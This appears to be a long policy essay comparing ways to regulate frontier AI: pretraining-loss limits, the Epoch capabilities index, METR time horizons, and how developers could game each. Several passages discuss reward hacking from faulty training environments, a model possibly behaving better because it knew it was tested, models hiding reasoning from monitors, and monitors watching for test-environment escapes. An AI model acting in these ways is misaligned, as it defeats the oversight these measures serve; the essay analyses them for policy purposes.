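If loss keeps falling at the new rate, developers have little time to agree on a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, entering the window in February 2027 and leaving it in March. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take nearly two and a half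 years. A straight line through less than a year of data is a weak basis for a forecast, but the European Commission would need more than four months to change its threshold even if it moved fast.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published curve corrects for the change.

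The change of tokenizer could matter a good deal. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, the same quality of prediction gives a 5% higher loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. GPT-4's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 without the model getting any worse. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, whereas the published curve shows almost none. The early decline would have been faster than it looks, and the break in 2026 less dramatic. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't by itself make loss fall faster two years later.

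If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code like its own, they would predict the test code better without improving as much at other things. No public evidence shows that this happened, and the mathematical results suggest that the newer models did become much more capable. A second test on text unrelated to OpenAI's code would largely settle whether training data explains the better predictions.

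Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because the company used different data. According to 机器之心, its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, at about 0.043 a year. The rate roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold, so Anthropic seems to have sped up too, but later and much less. Only about half of the fall since April, 0.013, came between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, and the rest came from unreleased models.

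### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and agreed with Pachocki's aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Kaplan also thinks loss reflects a model's abilities far better than training compute does. Kaplan believes algorithms have improved so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

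The disagreement is about using loss as a limit. Kaplan compared it with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
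| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are on different scales. Within each company, the models with almost equal loss differ by 10 to 22 points on the index, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan's table doesn't refute Pachocki's proposal, because Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't include reasoning training, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But the table shows how much loss leaves out. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, although OpenAI released the two models almost three years apart.

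There is also a case for stopping GPT-4.5 first. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has created, a limit should apply to what a model could do after further training. GPT-4.5 was a better pretrained model than the one behind o3, but it had not had o3's training in reasoning. Adding such training can take little compute, as DeepSeek showed when it turned V3 into R1 with 5% more training compute. On this view, the index underrated GPT-4.5, and its low pretraining loss was a better indicator of what it could do after further training.

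But someone would have had to choose the limit before knowing what reinforcement learning could do. Suppose developers had agreed in early 2024 that models at GPT-4o's loss were safe enough, based on what such models could do then. Within a year, the agreement would have allowed o1 and o3, which would have had much stronger abilities at the same loss. Developers would have needed a stricter limit just as they were discovering a new way to get more out of their existing models. A limit on loss fails here in the same way as a limit on compute, except that the breakthrough comes after pretraining.

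The two measures agree much better for the recent Claude models, all of which have had a lot of reinforcement learning:

| Claude model, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5, September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
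| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Sorting these seven models by loss gives almost the same order as sorting them by score; only Opus 5.5 and the August model are swapped. This gives Pachocki limited support, because everything about the models was improving at once. Mowshowitz raises the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematical results, which appeared when loss reached 0.76 but may have had other causes.

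The relationship between loss and ability also seems to change over time. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, while gains on the capabilities index had not sped up nearly as much. So a regulator could not use a fixed formula to convert a loss into a level of ability.

### Making loss look worse

Developers usually want a low loss, but a limit on how low it could go would give them a reason to want a higher one, at least on the official test, as long as the finished model was just as good. Kaplan describes several ways they could achieve this.

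The simplest way to game the measurement is to delay lowering the learning rate, which developers normally do towards the end of pretraining for a final improvement in loss. A developer could leave this step to a later stage of training and have the official measurement taken first. The learning rate's effect on loss also contributed to a mistake that Kaplan's own team made about model size in 2020.

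A developer could also give the model additional goals during pretraining, so that training focuses less on predicting the next token. It could use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage step by step and doesn't produce ordinary next-token probabilities. Or it could fail to prepare the model for the format of the test data. None of this requires deliberate cheating. Once loss determines whether a model may proceed, a developer choosing between two equally good methods has a reason to pick the one with the higher loss.

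Kaplan's strongest point is that gaming the pretraining loss does the developer almost no harm, since customers never see it. To get a lower score on an index of the finished model's abilities, a company has to sell a worse product or hide what its product can do, and an auditor is more likely to catch it.

An evaluator could undo some of these tricks by giving every pretrained model the same short finishing run, with a falling learning rate and some text in the test's format, before measuring its loss. The run would require access to the model's parameters and far less compute than pretraining. It would not help with text diffusion, and nobody has shown how well it would work against a developer who expected it.

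Kaplan warns that companies could also evade the limit by moving ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the lowest loss that any version of the model reaches during development, whatever the company calls the stage.

### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to stop pretraining early and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to use smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train those much harder on tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another risk from Anthropic's reply, which is that companies could build up a stock of better training methods while they wait and make a sudden jump when the limit is lifted.

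Kaplan argues that increasing reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than increasing pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to maximise its reward instead of doing what its users want. Kaplan links some recently reported misbehaviour to such faulty environments.

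As evidence that better pretraining helps, Kaplan cited an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same later stages of training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

The trend is consistent, but it is weak evidence. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. The audit also didn't compare a small pretrained model that had intensive reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one that had less, which is the choice a limit would create.

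Pachocki fears that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, leaving a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts the evidence for this. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request.

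According to IT之家, Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can also grow stronger and can check for specific actions, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. That may work for actions with visible effects, but it is less reassuring about a model that hides a plan until it acts. Neither company has published an experiment showing which danger is greater, and each worries more about the stage of training that the other would leave unrestricted.

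### The mix of measures Kaplan prefers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

- a general test score for the finished model, such as the capabilities index
- direct tests of whether the model can escape monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved
- outside evaluators working inside the company, with access like that of its employees
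- a waiting period before a new model may help to develop its successors

Anthropic had prepared some of this in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes ways to measure how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having evaluators inside their offices, according to 机器之心. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft.

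Kaplan's mix of measures covers more than loss does and is harder to evade, because a company would have to manipulate several measures at once. But Kaplan gives no index score or research speed at which a developer must pause, just as Pachocki gives no level of loss. Companies would also have to decide what happens when the measures disagree, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.

### Comparing one company with another

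Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A limit that applied to both companies would need a common test.

Microsoft has shown that this is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code, with OpenAI's permission. The model had a loss of 0.819, similar to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called this a special case and suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte, according to Mowshowitz.

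Bits per byte divides the total loss by the amount of raw text, which is the same for everybody, instead of by the number of tokens:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

where b is the average number of bytes in a token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 and a tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 0.90 with 5 bytes per token. The first looks better per token, but it needs 0.29 bits per byte and the second only 0.26. The second is the better predictor.

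The common test would also need more variety than one company's code, because models do better on the kinds of text that make up more of their training data, such as code or scientific papers. A regulator could use a mixture of code, research, fiction and everyday writing in several languages, and publish the share of each. Companies would argue about the shares, since any choice would favour some of them, but the regulator could at least apply the same mixture to all.

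The regulator also has to keep the test out of the training data. A model that has seen the test text will predict it too well, which makes its developer more likely to cross the limit. But any company that crosses the limit can claim that its low loss comes from leaked test data. A company that knows the test can also cheat by removing similar material from training, which raises its loss on the test more than it reduces the model's abilities.

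Testing models on secret text written after their training data was collected would prevent most of this. The regulator would have to replace the text regularly, and a loss of 0.70 on the new text would not mean the same as 0.70 on the old. It could adjust for this by keeping a few older models and measuring their loss on both. If their loss is 5% higher on the new text, the limit should rise by about 5%. The regulator would also have to check that people wrote the text, since AI-written text is easier for models to predict.

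Finally, someone has to run the test on the pretrained model. Outsiders can't work out the loss from the product, because companies usually sell only the finished version and reinforcement learning changes how a model predicts ordinary text. Evaluators inside the company could run the test without removing the model or giving the company the text in advance. A small or foreign developer with no such evaluators would have to be trusted or hand over its model.

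### Loss and the five tests

*Early knowledge.* A developer can forecast loss from small training runs and watch it throughout the large one, so it knows the loss months before it could test a finished model. The forecast is less certain than a budget of operations, but after a breakthrough, watching the loss is much more useful than counting operations. Suppose OpenAI trained a successor to its 0.732 model with the same compute and a method ten times as efficient. With the C^(−0.15) relationship, loss would fall to 0.69 if the floor is 0.60, and to 0.61 if the floor is 0.30. In the second case, the model would pass through Pachocki's window in a single run. OpenAI would see this and could stop at 0.70, while its count of operations would give no sign of anything unusual.

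Measuring loss also takes little compute. Running a model with 70 billion parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 48 minutes on one chip at the speed in the Commission's H100 example. A law could therefore require loss figures from firms far below any compute threshold, including a start-up with a new method that nobody else has heard of.

Pretraining loss reflects breakthroughs that make pretraining more efficient, which a compute threshold misses. It doesn't reflect better reinforcement learning methods. It also misses the gains from distillation when a developer fine-tunes an existing pretrained model on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did with six small models, because fine-tuning doesn't change the pretraining loss.

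Companies could make their losses comparable within months if they shared a test and let evaluators run it. The bigger weakness is that loss is easier to game than compute. A developer can easily raise its measured loss, but it is hard to understate compute without training a worse model. It is therefore much safer to have companies report loss for information than to use it to decide whether they may continue.

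Pretraining loss can miss gains in dangerous abilities because it is an average over every token in the test, and most tokens have nothing to do with weapons or computer attacks. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a text on virology, and new training data cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 2.0 to 1.0. The model now knows far more virology, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0001, too little to show up in the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published.

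A regulator could detect that kind of change by measuring loss separately on specialised texts, but this would still only test what the model knows. A model can predict every sentence of a laboratory manual and be unable to help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong.

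## Two scales built from test results: the Epoch index and METR's time horizon

Pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in later stages of training, so Kaplan wanted companies to look at a score for the finished model too. The two best-known scores of this kind are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. On either scale, two models that do equally well get the same score, even if one took many more operations to train.

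### How the index works

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Most early language models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, however much they differed in other ways. Recent models would all get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models, which often happens within months of its release.

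*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index, which fits a single formula to the results of many models on many benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a model with capability 150 takes a benchmark with difficulty 145 and slope 0.1. Then a(C − D) is 0.5, and the expected score is about 62%.

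The formula also shows how saturation works. A model at 160 should score 82% on the same benchmark, 20 percentage points more than the model at 150. A model at 190 should score 98.9% and one at 200 should score 99.6%. The models in each pair are ten points apart in capability, but a few wrongly marked questions would be enough to hide the difference between the second pair.

Models that have never taken the same test can be compared if other models link the tests. Suppose an old model took only an old test, a new model took only a new test, and each scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 10 points above the difficulty of the old test and 10 points below that of the new one. The new test is therefore 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one. *Rosetta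 Stone* fits all models and benchmarks at once in this way. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

Test scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so somebody has to choose them. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The paper gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. On the public index, which uses larger numbers, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, both without a margin of error, so these two models apparently anchor the scale.

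### What a breakthrough looks like on the index

Epoch AI's index gives Gopher 104 and Chinchilla 111, though a compute threshold would have treated them alike. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 137 with less than a tenth of the compute. The margins of error overlap a good deal for Gopher and Chinchilla, but not for Llama and V3.

The *Rosetta Stone* researchers also used the scores to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They assumed that

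C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared the same method and data. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. Their estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year comes from these two numbers, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

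With that value of k, ten times the compute adds about 9 points on the public index. A method ten times as efficient would add the same without extra compute. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's research, gives Epoch's estimate of recent progress as 14 points a year. A tenfold breakthrough used in a full-sized training run would therefore look like about eight months of progress at once, which is enough to notice.

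Something like this may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The April date doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because OpenAI did not release the first version of o1 until September. The estimated month may be a little off, or some other improvement may have come first.

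A regulator would want to know about such a change while it was happening. *Rosetta Stone* tested its method on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Such a result is a reason to ask developers questions, but it is much too unreliable to change a law automatically.

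### Versions inside the companies

In its assessment, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The main known difference between the two is that Anthropic's version includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

For older public models, the two versions mostly agree. o1 scores 142.3 on Epoch's list and 142.5 in the figures Kaplan used, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and 137. The gap is larger for o3, which scores 146.8 and 149. Two points equal about two months of progress, which hardly matters for a study of long-run trends but could matter to a company just above a legal limit. The newest Claude scores are harder to check, because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its help.

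OpenAI also has a version, on which the leading models' score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report. That is only slightly faster than Epoch's 14, without the doubling seen in Anthropic's figures.

### Effective compute

Before either scale existed, companies tried to correct the operation count by using effective compute, which adjusts training FLOP for the efficiency of the method. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. OpenAI's 2023 draft Preparedness Framework called for tests after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

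This trigger made sense for a company that knows its own methods. Its researchers can try a new method in small runs, estimate how efficient it is and schedule tests before the large run ends. Under a plain operation count, a company could have switched to a much better method without testing anything.

The efficiency factor is hard to estimate. Suppose a company's new model scores 5 points higher on the public index than its last one. The formula above converts this gain into a multiple of compute, but the result depends on k, which was 0.20 for the Llama 2 models and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Effective compute has grown 2.9-fold with the first value and 5.8-fold with the second, so a policy that requires tests after fourfold growth would require them only in the second case. Across the three generations of Llama, estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold.

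More data would narrow that range. But efficiency gains also vary with model size, which *Rosetta Stone* had too little data to account for, and with the kind of task, so one model could have several values of effective compute. If a regulator has to work out the efficiency factor from a test score, effective compute is only that score in different units, and the regulator might as well use the score itself.

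### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what a model can do in practice. A capability score of 150 has no obvious meaning, but most people can imagine a task that takes an engineer two hours.

METR first hires people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task counts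 as two hours long.

The model then attempts each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number at about eight, and METR more recently used six. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of the task's length on the horizontal axis. Written out, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is 50%.

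The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI agent spends on them, which is usually several times less than a person would. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes somebody new to the project, so a programmer who already knows the code could often do METR's two-hour tasks in less time.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives t = H / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β, which means a flatter curve, widens the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so nearly all of the apparent advance was on long tasks that the model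 still often failed.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple theory that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task lengthened by its 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, over three times the measured 80% horizon.

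The main reason for the difference is probably that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. That is right for an employer, but an attacker can tolerate many failures. With a 50% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. Retrying doesn't help, though, if a model always fails at a particular task, and the GPT-5 results suggest that this is common.

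### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the test in January with more and longer tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that revision.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
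| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
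| Best public model, on new tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours | |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row is from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

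The November figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above it. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 16 hours in April would have become about 60 hours by November. The November figure is lower than that, so either the new tasks give lower results or the April figure was too high, which is quite possible given its range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The measured speed also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2024, METR's old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days and the revised set gave 89. The revision also cut the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

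### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 the best models could do almost everything in the set. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results did little to set an upper limit on its estimate. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert.

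Adding long tasks takes a lot of labor, because someone has to do them. Having three people complete each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require over 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the next set would require 20 years of work. In its January revision, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the others.

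*BRIDGE* (2026) criticises the time horizon because each benchmark needs its own study of how long people take, and tries to predict those times from AI models' results instead. This would save a lot of money. But the more METR relied on such predictions, the more its measure would resemble Epoch's index, in which a task counts as hard when models fail at it. This would weaken the link to human work that made the time horizon easy to understand.

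The human times that METR does have are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed differed in speed from typical professionals as much as individuals usually differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

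Equal steps on the scale also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone watching for breakthroughs could have mistaken a small improvement for a large one while horizons were between 3 and 30 minutes.

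METR's newest tasks address another limitation of its older ones, nearly all of which a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Performance on such tasks is also hard to turn into a time horizon, because people disagree about whether the work was good.

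### Where the scales disagree

The two scales usually rank models similarly. *Rosetta Stone* found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, and it gives a fitted formula for converting one into the other. The formula implies that the horizon doubles for about every 4.5 points on the public index.

The formula doesn't seem to hold for 2026 models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, 27 points above GPT-5, which the formula would convert to a time horizon of roughly 200 hours. The longest time horizon METR reported for any public model in November was 27 hours. METR's harder tasks could explain part of the gap, and Anthropic's scores may not be fully comparable with Epoch's. Still, a regulator should not use a score on one scale to estimate a score on the other.

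A model can also look like a breakthrough on one scale and not on the other. Mythos looked like a leap on METR's graph, but Marcus points out that it was close to the trend on the ECI. METR tests mostly software work and the ECI covers more subjects, so a model that improves mainly at programming would produce this pattern.

Both scales may overstate what models can do outside tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on the scales greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its staff's two- to four-hour tasks. They also completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A METR-style curve through the two October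 figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of 27 hours.

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. OpenAI's real-world horizon would then have doubled in about five months, more slowly than METR's but still fast. This is a very rough estimate from two points on each curve, and researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and finds it hard to say what we can learn from the time horizon at all. Witkin objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people METR timed. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences in the tasks, and none of the original ones involved other agents. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a model with a 27-hour horizon could carry out a 27-hour attack on a company whose security staff are fighting back. They are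 weaker grounds for dismissing comparisons between models, since all the models took the same tests.

### Equal scores and unequal dangers

Epoch's index describes each model with a single number, which *Rosetta Stone* acknowledges is a simplification. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved understanding images. Gemini models, from Google DeepMind, showed the opposite pattern. In another analysis of the same data, Epoch found a second dimension and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at programming but weak at images and mathematics.

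In a hypothetical example of what this could mean for safety, two models take six tests, each with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. One of the tests measures how well the models can break into computer systems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the five other tests | 60% | 54% |
| Score on the hacking test | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Index | 149 | 149 |

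If the tests all have the same difficulty and slope, the index depends only on a model's average score, so the two models tie. On hacking alone, Model B would score 167, which is more than 15 months ahead of its overall score at 14 points a year. A legal limit at 155 on the overall index would cover neither model. If the index had no hacking test, Model B would score 147 and look weaker than the other model.

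The time horizon measures some dangerous abilities more directly than the index does, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and the long, independent work that an AI system would need to do to escape human control. A regulator can learn almost nothing from it about the risk of biological weapons. A model that failed most of METR's machine-learning tasks but passed most of its cybersecurity tasks would have a quite ordinary overall horizon. A separate test for each danger would avoid this averaging.

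### A score as a legal trigger

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on the developer of every model that scored at least 150 on a public index. It would cover a model made with a new and efficient method, however much compute was used to train it. Like a compute threshold, the law would cover more models every year. But those models would be about as capable as the ones legislators had in mind when they chose the score, whereas a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

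The margins of error would cause many disputes. On Epoch AI's list of models released up to December 2025, the margins of seven models include 150. GPT-5.2's range, for example, is 149 to 157, or about seven months of progress. A law could set the limit a few points below the level that worries officials, though it would then cover some models a few months earlier than necessary. A company placed over the limit by mistake could appeal, as the European rules already allow for compute.

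Changes to the test are a bigger problem. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6. If the law had set a limit of three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 from below the limit to above it. Epoch's scores can also change when researchers add new benchmarks and refit the formula. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight. A regulator would have to freeze one version of the test for legal purposes, replace it on announced dates, and run some older models on both versions to find the equivalent limit on the new one.

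A frozen test would saturate, but this is less of a problem for a legal limit than for measuring progress. METR could not tell whether Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours or 66, but it could still be fairly sure that the horizon was above four hours, which is enough to apply a four-hour legal limit. Officials would need harder tests only if they wanted a second limit for more capable models.

Both scales require a model to test, so the actual scores come too late to require protection against theft during training. A developer can forecast the index from smaller models trained with the same method, since scores rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute, but a new method or a new kind of reinforcement learning makes that forecast unreliable. METR's evaluations also take at least one to two weeks, because staff check by hand whether a model has cheated, and METR doesn't have the capacity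 to test every notable model.

The result also depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. METR ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes with one and 164 with the other, while GPT-4o did better with the first. These differences are within the margins of error, but METR found that two of the five models really did perform better with the older software.

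Companies now have an incentive to score as high as they can. A legal limit on scores would give some of them a reason to test with poor tools or little time for reasoning, and to report the lower score. Trained evaluators could rerun the tests with better tools and a generous budget, which is practical for a few dozen models a year. A model might also improve after release if somebody builds better tools for it or trains it further. Its compute total would hardly change, but its score could cross the limit. The law would have to specify who must test it again.

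Because of these drawbacks, a score is a poor replacement for a compute threshold, but it is a useful addition below it. A law could keep the present duties for very large training runs and require every developer above a much lower amount of compute to run a common set of benchmarks before release. That lower amount could be, for example, the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Small companies can afford automatic benchmarks, and evaluators could save the slow and expensive work for models with high scores.

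Under such a rule, the start-up whose model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to report its scores before it could sell access in Europe. Officials would then learn in time if the model matched the leaders at most tasks, but a model that was good only at hacking, like Model B, could still pass as ordinary unless hacking scores from the common set were reported separately.

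## Testing dangerous abilities directly

A model can have a dangerous skill that its general score doesn't show, so companies and government institutes also test for particular dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some tests are exam questions that a computer can mark in minutes, while others are experiments with people that take months.

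### From exam questions to laboratory trials

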